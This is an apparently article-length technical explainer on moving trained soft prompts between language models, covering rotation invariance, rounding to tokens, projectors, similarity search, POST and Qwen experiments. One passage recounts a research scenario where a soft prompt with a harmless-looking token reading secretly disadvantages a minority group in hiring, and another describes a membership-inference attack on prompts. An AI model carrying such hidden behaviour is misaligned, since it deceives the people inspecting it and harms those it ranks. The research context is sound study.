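DistilBERT did better than the other targets with BERT-base's vectors. It was distilled from BERT-base, meaning that it is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. DistilRoBERTa was distilled from RoBERTa-base. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that soft prompts transfer decently within these two pairs, probably because the distilled models' embeddings started out as copies of the larger models'. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, with the hand-written prompt as the baseline.

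| Source | Target | Hand-written prompt | Copied soft prompt | Target's own soft prompt | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | DistilRoBERTa | 23.80% | 39.86% | 45.26% | 75% |
| DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base | 26.36% | 41.04% | 46.17% | 74% |
| BERT-base | DistilBERT | 6.75% | 11.89% | 46.41% | 13% |
| DistilBERT | BERT-base | 34.82% | 33.71% | 48.25% | −8% |

Prompts copied between the RoBERTa pair kept about three quarters of the gain in both directions, while those copied between the BERT pair did much worse. DistilBERT's vectors scored 33.71% on BERT-base, which is high for a copied soft prompt but slightly worse than the hand-written prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues do not explain the difference between the pairs.

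A common origin for the embeddings seems to matter more than a similar design. Vectors copied between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base fail, even though the two models have similar designs and the same embedding dimension, and both learned from English text by filling in blanks. Copying mostly works between RoBERTa-base and DistilRoBERTa, which differ in size and training data but have embeddings with a common origin.

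### Rotating a model without changing its output

Two models can behave identically on all text and still need different soft prompts. To see why, take any model with embedding dimension d and choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a d × d matrix with QQᵀ = I. Multiplying a vector by Q rotates or reflects it without changing its length, and multiplying by Qᵀ reverses this. Then build a second model from the first:

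1. Multiply every embedding by Q, so that a token's embedding e becomes eQ. Do the same to the numbers that mark a token's position.
2. Replace every weight matrix W that takes the array of vectors as input with QᵀW.
3. Replace every weight matrix W that adds its result back to the array with WQ.
4. Replace the final matrix W, which turns the last layer's vectors into token scores, with QᵀW.

For any token, the first layer of the new model computes (eQ)(QᵀW) = eW, as the original model does. Step 3 rotates each layer's result so that the next layer can reverse the rotation in the same way, and step 4 reverses it at the end. The two models therefore give the same probabilities for every text, so a text prompt transfers between them without loss.

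A soft prompt vector s doesn't come from the embedding table, so step 1 doesn't change it. If someone copies s into the new model, the first layer computes sQᵀW instead of sW. The new model therefore processes s as the old one would have processed sQᵀ, which is generally a different vector. To get the original effect, the user would have to supply sQ. Nobody knows the right correction for two real models, but *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) estimates one from the embeddings of tokens that both models share.

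*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that this construction leaves a transformer's output unchanged. The paper used it to shrink models, including Llama 2 70B, by choosing rotations that make some columns of the array matter little, then deleting those columns. The theorem has a condition on the normalisation layers, which the four steps skipped.

Transformers rescale each row of the array between layers. RMSNorm, a common way to do this, divides the row by its length. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after, and the theorem applies directly. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the row's numbers, which a rotation can change. For example, the row (1, 1) has mean 1, so the subtraction turns it into (0, 0). Rotating the row by 90 degrees gives (−1, 1), which has mean 0, so the subtraction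 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*). LayerNorm also multiplies each column by a learned scale, which is likewise tied to that particular column.

Ashkboos and colleagues therefore convert LayerNorm models before rotating them. They move the mean subtraction into the embedding table and the weight matrices before each LayerNorm, and the learned scales into the matrices after it. The converted model uses RMSNorm without scales and produces the same output. Some versions of RMSNorm also have learned scales, which must be moved in the same way.

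The older models in the LAMA tests don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses the theorem to run models with 4-bit numbers, assumes a network that normalises before each block of computation, but BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each block. The scaled result goes both into the next block and along a shortcut around it, so moving the scales into the block's weights would change what passes along the shortcut.

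A narrower version of the argument still applies to BERT. Reordering the 768 columns of the embedding table changes neither the mean nor the length of any row. If the later weights and scales are reordered to match, the model's output stays the same, but a soft prompt in the old order has its numbers in the wrong columns. Nothing in training makes two models that start from different random weights end up with the same order.

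### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and scores an answer by taking the dot product of each input vector with a fixed readout vector w = (1, 0). A token with embedding (3, 1) then contributes 3 to the score, and the soft prompt vector s = (2, 0) contributes 2.

Rotating the model by 90 degrees changes the token's embedding to (−1, 3) and the readout to (0, 1), so the token still contributes 3. The copied prompt is still (2, 0), so it now contributes 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If it had been rotated too, it would be (0, 2) and would still contribute 2.

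When the rotation angle is θ, the copied prompt contributes 2 cos θ to the score. At 60 degrees the contribution is 1, half of its original value. At 180 degrees it is −2, so the prompt lowers the score it was trained to raise.

### How much survives a random rotation

In two dimensions, 90 degrees is an unlucky choice. In hundreds of dimensions almost every rotation is nearly that bad. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked out how much of an effect survives on average when the rotation is uniformly random. They assume a linear readout w, as in the example, and an added vector that points in the same direction as w, which gives the largest effect for its length. The share of the effect that survives is

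R = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the rotated w.

A random rotation sends w in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so the average of R² is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the average of R itself 0. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

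√(2/(πd)).

| Embedding dimension d | Average size of the surviving effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 768 (BERT-base) | 2.9% |
| 1,024 (BERT-large) | 2.5% |
| 4,096 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 1.2% |

(The approximation is poor for d = 2, so the first figure comes from the exact formula.)

In half of all cases the remaining effect also has the wrong sign. Rotations that preserve much of the effect are rare, and they become much rarer as the dimension grows. Gupta and colleagues show that the chance of R exceeding 10% in either direction is at most about 4% for d = 768 and about 3 in a billion for d = 4,096. In their tests on real language models of equal dimension, soft prompts mostly failed on models other than the one they were trained on.

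### What the estimate leaves out

The 2.9% for BERT-base doesn't predict accuracy, because a real model passes a soft prompt through many nonlinear layers, and the prompt also changes how the model processes the rest of the input. Accuracy doesn't scale with the effect on the scores either, since a prompt with 3% of its original effect may not change a single answer. In the tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues, copied soft prompts averaged 1.8% accuracy over the 38 pairs of models that were not teacher and student. This is about 4% of what the models scored with their own soft prompts, and its closeness to 2.9% is probably a coincidence.

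The estimate also assumes that the two models differ only by a random rotation. Separately trained models differ in other ways too, so a copied prompt has more reasons to fail. Models with a shared history may hardly be rotated relative to each other, and then much more than 3% can survive. This is probably the case for DistilRoBERTa.

Real embedding tables have a good deal in common. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every two embeddings of the same 20,000 tokens. They then measured how strongly these similarities correlated between models. The correlation was high for most pairs of models in a family, and close to 1 for each Llama 3 base model and its instruction-tuned version.

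A high correlation suggests that a suitable conversion might work, because the tokens have similar positions relative to one another, but it doesn't mean that a soft prompt can be copied directly. Rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so a model and a rotated version of it would have a correlation of exactly 1, and a copied soft prompt could still fail completely. There is better reason to expect direct copying to work between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because instruction tuning continues from the base model's weights, so the columns of the two embedding tables start out with the same meaning.

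Lee and colleagues also found an exception in Llama 3. Most of the models they studied use one table both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, but the 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B versions of Llama 3 have separate tables. Their output tables correlated well with those of other sizes, while the correlation for their input tables was low. This matters for soft prompts because they are fed to the model as input.

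Copying can still partly succeed between more distant relatives, as *Your Model Already Knows* found for two successive Qwen models in 2026.

### Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens

Text avoids the rotation problem because each model looks up tokens in its own table. Discretisation turns a soft prompt into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. The resulting tokens will run on any model, but the prompt usually no longer works, even on the source model.

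Rakotonirina and colleagues found that soft prompts for BERT-base scored 48.26%, but only 1.21% on the same model after being discretised into tokens. Wu and colleagues found a smaller loss, from 50.56% to 12.93% on BERT-base and from 46.24% to 13.51% on RoBERTa-base. Moving the tokens to other models then lowered the scores only slightly further.

| Source of the discretised prompt | Score on the source | Scores on the five other models |
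|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.93% | 10.8% to 12.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 13.51% | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| BERT-large | 11.02% | 5.6% to 11.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6.22% | 0.7% to 3.2% |

The tokens transfer between models, at least from the two base-size sources, but they have lost most of the soft prompt's usefulness. Every score in the table is below the hand-written prompt's score on the same target.

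The gap between 1.21% and 12.93% is surprisingly large for set-ups that look so similar. Both studies used BERT-base and LAMA, and trained the vectors with OptiPrompt from random starting values. They tested on somewhat different sets of facts, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that several relations ended up with the same nearest tokens, and a prompt that is the same for place of birth and manufacturer does not specify which one the model should supply.

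The definition of "nearest" may matter here. It can mean the smallest distance or the largest dot product, and the dot product favours tokens with long embeddings, so a few such tokens could be chosen repeatedly. Neither paper states which it used.

Changing the starting point doesn't make the method work. Rakotonirina and colleagues also started training from the embeddings of random tokens or of the hand-written prompt. After training, the nearest tokens were always the ones they had started with, so rounding to them returned the original text. The improvements from training lay in small movements around those tokens, which rounding discards. PEZ avoids this problem by rounding at every step of the search.

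Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest tokens need to have to do with a soft prompt's function. They worked with GPT-2 Large and five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. For each task they tried to find a good soft prompt whose nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. Training started at the embeddings of the chosen text and minimised

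task loss + γ × average squared distance from those embeddings,

with γ = 0.01. The second term keeps the vectors close to the text while the first makes them work.

This worked with almost any text. Accuracy was 0.6% to 2.3% lower, in relative terms, than with soft prompts trained without the second term. The nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on four tasks and by 86% on the fifth, question classification. One prompt for sorting news scored 89.2% even though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The nearest tokens of a prompt for grading film reviews formed a line of program code.

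Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly described the task. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, the same as with irrelevant texts.

They offer two reasons for these results. First, each token has a whole region of the embedding space around it, so infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token. Second, the many layers after the embedding lookup can turn small differences between vectors in that region into large differences in output. In line with this, the loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest.

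The overlap with the chosen text also depended on the prompt's length, falling below 60% with only four vectors and becoming nearly complete with 14 or more. The LAMA prompts of Wu and colleagues had five vectors, close to the length at which Khashabi and colleagues found low overlap. Khashabi and colleagues also pulled the vectors towards the text on purpose, so their experiment shows that such prompts exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The LAMA prompts that never left their starting tokens suggest that training can produce them without that pull, at least when it begins at real tokens.

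People checking a soft prompt can't safely infer what it does from its nearest tokens. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. Its nearest tokens form a harmless description of the task, which the customer accepts as an explanation, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group. If the customer's few test examples include nobody from that group, the tests won't reveal the problem either.

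## Soft prompts converted for another model, and a 2026 exception

Rounding a soft prompt to tokens makes it portable but destroys most of its effect. Another option is to convert it into new vectors that suit the target model. Conversion methods rely on something the two models share, which can be a task both can do, a set of tokens in both vocabularies, or their outputs on the same text.

### A trained projector

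Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, train a small neural network, called a projector, that takes a soft prompt for the source and outputs one for the target. Their prompts have 100 vectors, which the projector joins into one long list of numbers P. It then computes

P̃ = W₂ σ(W₁P + b₁) + b₂

and cuts the result into 100 vectors for the target. Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂. The two models can have different embedding dimensions, because the shapes of the matrices can be chosen to fit.

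The hardest test converted prompts from RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million parameters, to T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. Both models have 1,024-dimensional embeddings in this test (another release of T5-XXL has 4,096), so each prompt contains 102,400 numbers. With a middle layer of 768 units, the projector has about 157 million parameters.

Su and colleagues tried two ways of training it:

- Distance minimising: train soft prompts for the same task on both models, then adjust the projector until its output is close to the target's own prompt.
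- Task tuning: feed the projector's output to the target, run the target on labelled examples, and use the gradient to adjust the projector.

They trained each projector on a single task, either judging the sentiment of laptop reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They then used the projectors to convert RoBERTa-large's prompts for other tasks, including SNLI, which is similar to MNLI, and QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. All figures are T5-XXL's accuracies in percent.

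| Task | Random vectors | Distance minimising on laptop reviews | Task tuning on laptop reviews | Task tuning on MNLI | T5-XXL's own soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 19.8 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0 | 17.5 | 85.7 | 17.0 | 88.1 |
| Film reviews | 49.0 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 | 97.4 |
| MNLI | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| SNLI | 31.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
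| QQP | 36.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 90.0 |

Distance minimising produced projectors that worked only for the task they were trained on. Task tuning also worked for tasks of the same type. For example, the projector trained on laptop reviews could convert prompts for restaurant and film reviews. Neither method worked for other types of task.

These results don't prove that the projector carries information about the task from one model to the other. The list b₂ alone has as many numbers as a whole T5-XXL prompt, so training could have turned it into a good prompt for laptop reviews, which the projector would output almost regardless of its input. Such a prompt would probably work on restaurant reviews too, since Su and colleagues found that soft prompts on a single model usually work for other tasks of the same type. It would also fail on other types of task, as in the table. Feeding the projector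 random vectors instead of RoBERTa-large's prompt would show whether the input matters.

The failure of distance minimising fits another of their findings. When a prompt was reused for a different task on the same model, the best predictor of success was how much two prompts activated the same neurons in the upper layers. On RoBERTa-large, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.50 with transfer, compared with 0.45 for the best measure that compared the vectors directly.

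A converted prompt can also be a starting point for ordinary training on the target model. When training started from the MNLI projector's output, T5-XXL matched the accuracy of a normally trained SNLI prompt 30 times faster, but training until the score stopped improving was only 1.4 times faster.

### Matching similarities to shared tokens

Wu and colleagues wanted a method that needs no task data and no training through the target model's layers. Lester and colleagues worked under similar limits in 2022 when recycling prompts after a model update. With their best settings, 88.9% of the recycled prompts beat the baselines on the new model, though the team reported much room for improvement.

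Wu and colleagues describe a soft prompt vector by its position relative to known tokens. Let a₁, …, a_k be the source's embeddings of k tokens that are in both vocabularies. The description of a prompt vector v is the list of its cosine similarities to them:

r(v) = (cos(v, a₁), …, cos(v, a_k))

The target has its own embeddings b₁, …, b_k for the same tokens, which give a description r′(u) of any vector u in its space. The method starts with a random u and uses gradient descent to find the one that maximises

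cos(r(v), r′(u)).

It repeats this for each of the five vectors in the prompt. The length of the description depends on the number of tokens, not the embedding dimension, so the two models can have different dimensions.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the source model's embeddings of two shared tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompt vector is (3, 4). Its cosine similarities to those embeddings are 0.6 and 0.8. If the target is the same model rotated by 90 degrees, its embeddings for the tokens are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the direction with the same similarities is (−0.8, 0.6). The rotation sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which points in that direction, so the search finds the right direction without needing to know the rotation.

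Cosine similarity ignores length, however, so the search can't tell that the original vector had length 5. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale every number in the new prompt:

ũ = (u − μ_u) / σ_u × σ + μ

Here μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in the new prompt, and μ and σ are those of the target's token embeddings. This step considerably improved transfer between different models but slightly reduced accuracy when the source and target were the same.

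The models in the study share 17,230 tokens. For each prompt vector, the method keeps the 8,192 highest similarities and sets the rest to zero. Keeping all the similarities gave slightly worse results, perhaps because the embeddings of rare words are less well trained.

With several source models, the search maximises the sum of the cosines to find a u that fits all their descriptions at once. The idea is that a prompt from one model contains some of that model's quirks, which a second source can help cancel out.

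The table shows LAMA accuracies in percent, with a dash where the target was also a source. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, has embeddings of only 128 numbers.

| Source | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-base | ALBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 31.40 | 17.68 | 21.07 | 20.83 | 16.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.33 | 27.52 | – | 25.09 | 26.11 | 24.72 |
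| BERT-large | 26.78 | – | 7.64 | 16.91 | 15.10 | 13.44 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3.81 | 12.45 | 3.63 | – | 4.48 | 2.94 |
| BERT-base + BERT-large | – | – | 27.60 | 23.21 | 23.67 | 22.32 |
| BERT-base + RoBERTa-base | – | 32.83 | – | 25.26 | 27.13 | 26.54 |
| Hand-written prompt | 30.64 | 32.22 | 20.48 | 23.59 | 18.63 | 24.44 |
| Target's own soft prompt | 50.56 | 51.97 | 46.24 | 41.06 | 42.98 | 43.78 |

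The converted prompts are far better than copied ones, which mostly scored below 1%, but on most targets they have little or no advantage over hand-written prompts. Wu and colleagues write that prompts from both base models surpass the hand-written ones. For RoBERTa-base this holds on four of five targets, mostly by small margins, but for BERT-base it holds only on ALBERT-base. Prompts from BERT-base and RoBERTa-base together beat the hand-written ones on all four remaining targets. They kept 35% of the available gain on ALBERT-base and between 3% and 11% on the others.

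Token strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues found by search on BERT-base did better on other models than soft prompts converted from the same model. The token strings beat hand-written prompts by 11.2 points on BERT-large and 6.2 on RoBERTa-large, while the converted soft prompts fell short of hand-written ones by 0.8 and 2.5 points.

Soft prompts trained on large models transferred poorly, especially those from RoBERTa-large. Wu and colleagues suggest that many soft prompts work equally well on a large model, so the one that training finds is more likely to be specific to that model.

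The method worked better on classification, where the model only has to choose among a few labels. On film reviews, prompts converted from RoBERTa-base scored 84.63% on RoBERTa-large. A hand-written prompt scored 69.95% and a soft prompt trained for RoBERTa-large scored 90.94%, so the converted prompts achieved about 70% of the available gain. Prompts from RoBERTa-base also beat hand-written ones on three sizes of GPT-2, but prompts from GPT-2 did badly on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

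Wu and colleagues also report that their search usually beats a "neural projector", for which they cite Su and colleagues. But Wu's group trained that projector to map the embeddings of shared tokens from one model to the other, without any prompts or task data, so the comparison doesn't show that the search is better than task tuning.

### Tuning on a small copy of the target

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, consider a customer with private data and a provider that keeps its model's weights to itself. They cite NVIDIA's NeMo service as an example of current practice, in which a customer who wants a soft prompt has to send the provider the training data. Their method, POST, avoids this:

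1. The provider distils its model into a much smaller one and gives it to the customer. It only has to do this once for all customers.
2. The customer trains a soft prompt on the small model, using the private data.
3. The customer sends the soft prompt to the provider, which adapts it to the large model using public text.

The provider starts with a copy of the customer's prompt p_s and adjusts it by gradient descent into a prompt p_t for the large model. Write s(p, x) for the small model's output on a public text x with prompt p, and s(x) for its output without a prompt. Define t(p, x) and t(x) in the same way for the large model. The provider minimises (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, where

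L₁ = Σ D(t(p_t, x), s(p_s, x))

L₂ = Σ D(t(p_t, x) − t(x), s(p_s, x) − s(x))

The sums run over the public texts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures mismatch. L₁ pushes the large model to give the same outputs as the small one. L₂ pushes the prompt to change the large model's outputs in the way that it changed the small model's. L₂ matters because the provider deliberately makes the small model weak so that customers keep paying for the large one. The setting α determines the balance between L₁ and L₂, and Wang and colleagues recommend a higher value when the large model already does well without a prompt.

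They tested POST on Llama 2 7B, distilling it from 32 layers to 2 and from 6.7 billion parameters to 0.67 billion. They adapted each prompt twice, with a different public dataset each time. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the share of the gain calculated from their figures.

| Private task | Small model with its prompt | Large model, no prompt | Prompt copied unchanged | POST, two public datasets | Large model's own soft prompt | Share of gain kept |
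|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.78 | 78.67 | 55.28 | 89.33 and 90.02 | 94.84 | 66% and 70% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 54.12 | 44.50 | 41.70 | 57.55 and 61.15 | 72.03 | 47% and 60% |
| Topics of TV news | 77.92 | 76.57 | 54.23 | 86.71 and 79.59 | 93.47 | 60% and 18% |
| Opinion phrases | 83.82 | 53.11 | 32.96 | 87.37 and 76.18 | 92.36 | 87% and 59% |

With the better public dataset, POST kept between 60% and 87% of the gain. But that gain is measured against a weak baseline, in which the model gets no instruction, only the text followed by a few words such as "it was", and the label with the highest probability of coming next is taken as the answer. On tasks that need a longer answer (extracting a film's director or genre from a description), POST kept only 22% and 27% of the gain.

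The choice of public data matters a lot. It should involve a similar task, and the provider has to choose it without seeing the private data. For opinion phrases, film reviews worked well as public data, but yes/no questions gave 76.18%, so the customer would have been better off using the small model.

The copied prompts did worse than no prompt at all, even though the small model's embeddings started as copies of the large model's. Copying mostly worked between RoBERTa-base and DistilRoBERTa, whose embeddings also share an origin, so a shared origin alone does not ensure that copying works. Perhaps it failed in the first case because cutting 32 layers to 2 changes much more of what happens to a vector after the embedding lookup.

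Distillation still helped the conversion. Wang and colleagues trained another two-layer model with the same starting weights and the same books, but without the large model's outputs. On four of five tasks, prompts did about as well on this model as on the distilled one. But after conversion, its prompts were less accurate than the distilled model's on all five (85.38% against 90.02% on film reviews, and 45.65% against 61.15% on tweets).

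Keeping the training data local doesn't make the method fully private, because the soft prompt can reveal information about that data. Wang and colleagues used an attack on RoBERTa-base prompts to test whether a given example was in the training set. The attack scored 0.561 on film reviews, where random guessing would score 0.5. Training with differential privacy, which limits and blurs each example's influence, reduced the score to 0.526. With differential privacy on Llama 2 7B, POST still reached 89.91% on film reviews.

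Wang and colleagues also compared POST with text prompts from the *DP-OPT* method, run without its privacy protection. POST scored higher on six of seven tasks, including film reviews (90.14% against 81.65%), while the text prompts scored higher on classifying questions (58.00% against 53.40%). However, the text prompts were written by GPT-2 and the two-layer Llama, both much weaker than the Vicuna-7B used in the original *DP-OPT* experiments. The POST scores also come from the best public dataset for each task. The similarity search of Wu and colleagues did badly, with 62.38% on film reviews, below the large model's score without a prompt. Wang and colleagues write that the search needs the private data, but its equations use only the source prompt and the two embedding tables.

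### What the conversions need from the target

| Method | What it learns the conversion from | Access to the target for the conversion | Access to the target for using the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | Prompts trained on both models, or labelled examples | Gradients | Vector input |
| Similarity search | Tokens in both vocabularies | Embedding table | Vector input |
| POST | A distilled model and public text | Gradients, which the provider computes | Vector input |

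The similarity search needs the least access to the target model because it never runs that model. With POST, the customer needs only a computer that can train a prompt on the small model, but the provider must be willing to distil its model, run the conversion and accept the converted prompt. For GPT-2 XL and the film reviews, POST took 409 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 2,660 minutes for training a prompt directly on the large model. Distillation added a one-off 1,203 minutes.

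All three methods produce an array of vectors that someone has to insert after the target model's embedding lookup, even when the user does no training on that model. None of them works with a model that accepts only text.

### Copying between two Qwen models

Copying a soft prompt's vectors unchanged usually fails between unrelated models. The main evidence that copying can help comes from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. They trained soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B and loaded them into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without conversion.

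The task was to find objects in images and draw boxes around them. The 20 datasets range from aerial photographs to medical scans, with ten annotated images to train on. Scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately. Most prompts had one to three vectors, placed between the image and a text query naming the objects to find.

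On Qwen3-VL-8B, the soft prompts raised the mean score from 10.8 to 14.7. On Qwen3.5-9B, the copied prompts raised it from 9.9 to 10.7. That model's scores rose on thirteen datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and fell on seven, by an average of 3.1.

*Your Model Already Knows* describes this as recovering about 17% of the adaptation gap, or 0.8 of 4.8 points. But that gap is the difference between the newer model without a prompt and the older model with one. The researchers didn't train soft prompts on Qwen3.5-9B, so we don't know how much its own prompts would have gained or what share of that gain the converted prompts kept.

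### Soft2Hard

The same study also turned the soft prompts into text, with a method called Soft2Hard. Asking the model directly what the vectors mean didn't work. Training had started each vector at the embedding of a space character, and the model usually took it for a space. The researchers instead had the model use the soft prompt while describing images:

1. For each training image, insert the soft prompt and ask the model to describe the objects before it marks them.
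2. Have the model condense all the descriptions into a single instruction.
3. Give this instruction to the model as ordinary text, without the soft prompt.

A small arithmetic experiment shows why context matters. The researchers trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model add two numbers without any instruction. When they asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When they put two numbers after the vectors and asked what the task was, it answered "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?"

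On Qwen3-VL-8B, the Soft2Hard text scored 12.5 mAP, the same as the study's best dedicated method for searching text prompts. Most of that score came from describing and summarising the images, since the same steps without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Adding the soft prompt improved results on ten datasets and worsened them on the other ten.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.5-9B either the copied vectors or the Soft2Hard text from the same prompts. The vectors did better on 18 of the 20 datasets, with a mean score of 11.6 against 9.3 for the text. The researchers conclude that moving a soft prompt as text loses information.

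This doesn't show that vectors transfer better than text in general. Qwen3.5-9B scored 9.9 with only the names of the objects and lower with the Soft2Hard text, so the vectors beat a text prompt that had reduced the model's score. A stronger test would use a dedicated search to find text prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, then try them on Qwen3.5-9B.

### Two means for the same vectors

The mean for the copied vectors is 10.7 in one comparison and 11.6 in the other, although both use the same prompts loaded in the same way. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it gives the first set of results by category and the second by dataset, so readers can see where they differ. The last two columns below are calculated from the individual dataset results.

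| Category (number of datasets) | No prompt | Copied vectors, first comparison | Copied vectors, second comparison | Soft2Hard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial (2) | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Documents (2) | 7.4 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Flora and fauna (4) | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Industrial (3) | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Medical (2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sports (2) | 4.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
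| Other (5) | 8.1 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| All (20) | 9.9 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 9.3 |

Nearly all of the difference is in the Industrial and Other categories. The Industrial figures would fit if one dataset, recode-waste, had scored 0 in the first comparison, perhaps because a run failed, and 9.8 in the second. This is a guess based on the arithmetic. With the second set of results, the mean gain from copying is 1.7 points instead of 0.8, and the 2.9-point loss on Industrial becomes a small gain.

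### How much of the gain could be chance

The results come from a single trained prompt per dataset. When the researchers retrained prompts with other random seeds on eight datasets, the scores on Qwen3-VL-8B typically varied by 20–28% of their mean. If the copied prompts vary as much, and independently across datasets, the mean over 20 datasets would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1 point, about the size of the smaller estimate of the gain. Gains on 13 of the 20 datasets are also weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13% of the time.

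Some individual gains are harder to dismiss. The two sports datasets averaged 4.5 without a prompt, so the lacrosse dataset can't have scored much above 9, but it scored 17.1 with the copied vectors. Repeated tests of the same vectors on the older model gave nearly the same scores, so this prompt probably does help Qwen3.5-9B. A prompt from another training run might not. On the older model, a lacrosse prompt scored 24.1 with the original seed but only 11.0 and 13.2 with two others.

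The researchers also chose the prompts partly by their test scores on Qwen3-VL-8B. For each dataset they tried placing the vectors before or after the text query and kept the better version. This inflates the 14.7 on the older model but affects the newer model's comparison less.

### Possible explanations

*Your Model Already Knows* suggests that the vectors carry some information that any model could use, but that most of their value depends on the embedding geometry of the original model. The study doesn't compare the two models' embeddings, so this remains conjecture.

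Perhaps the columns of the two embedding tables still partly mean the same thing, for example because the newer model inherited weights from an older one. The similarities that Lee and colleagues found within other model families can't settle this, because a rotation would leave them unchanged. One could test this directly by finding the rotation that best maps one Qwen table onto the other and measuring how far it is from no rotation.

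The way the prompts were trained may also have limited the damage. On LAMA, only the soft prompt specified which fact to supply, so a useless prompt scored about zero. Here the text query still names the objects, so a prompt with no effect would leave the score at 9.9. The trained vectors also stayed close to the embedding of a space character. If the newer model has a similar embedding for that character, the copied vectors may be fairly harmless even where they don't help.

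Some of the gain might not depend on the exact vectors. On nine datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors, and 9.9 when each vector was replaced with the nearest text token. Putting almost any extra token between the image and the query may help a little, on either model. Testing Qwen3.5-9B with plain spaces or random vectors in the same place would separate this effect from what the prompts learned, but nobody has reported such a test.

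The evidence also covers only one pair of models, in one direction. The researchers trained new soft prompts on Google's Gemma-4-12B as well, and these beat the baseline on five of eight datasets, but they didn't copy any prompts between Gemma and Qwen.

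## Optimised instructions exchanged among models of 2025 and 2026

Most prompt optimisers from 2025 and 2026 work with text instead of vectors. One language model rewrites the instructions for another, and anyone can paste the resulting prose into a third. Studies of this kind of transfer have had mixed results. One optimised prompt helped all seven models that received it, but another did not work on any model that received it.

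### One round of GEPA

GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses two models. The source model answers questions, and a rewriting model, often a stronger one, revises the source model's prompt. In their chess study, Lesort and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the rewriting model. With a plain instruction it solves about 55% of the puzzles, while the eight models it wrote for solve between 6% and 32%. One round goes roughly like this:

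1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates. At the start, the pool contains only the plain instruction.
2. The source model tries three training puzzles with this prompt.
3. A program scores the answers and comments on the failures. It distinguishes unreadable answers, illegal moves, and legal moves that don't solve the puzzle. For the last kind, the comment advises looking again at "forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies". It can also include the expected move.
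4. The rewriting model receives the prompt, the attempts and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
5. The source model tries the new prompt, which joins the pool if it scores better.

The search repeats this until it has used a budget of about 3,400 scored answers.

In step 1, GEPA keeps each prompt that is the best available on some puzzle, not just the one with the highest average. If prompt A solves puzzles 1, 2 and 3 out of four, and prompt B solves only puzzle 4, GEPA keeps both. A later rewrite can start from B, and GEPA can also merge two candidates into one.

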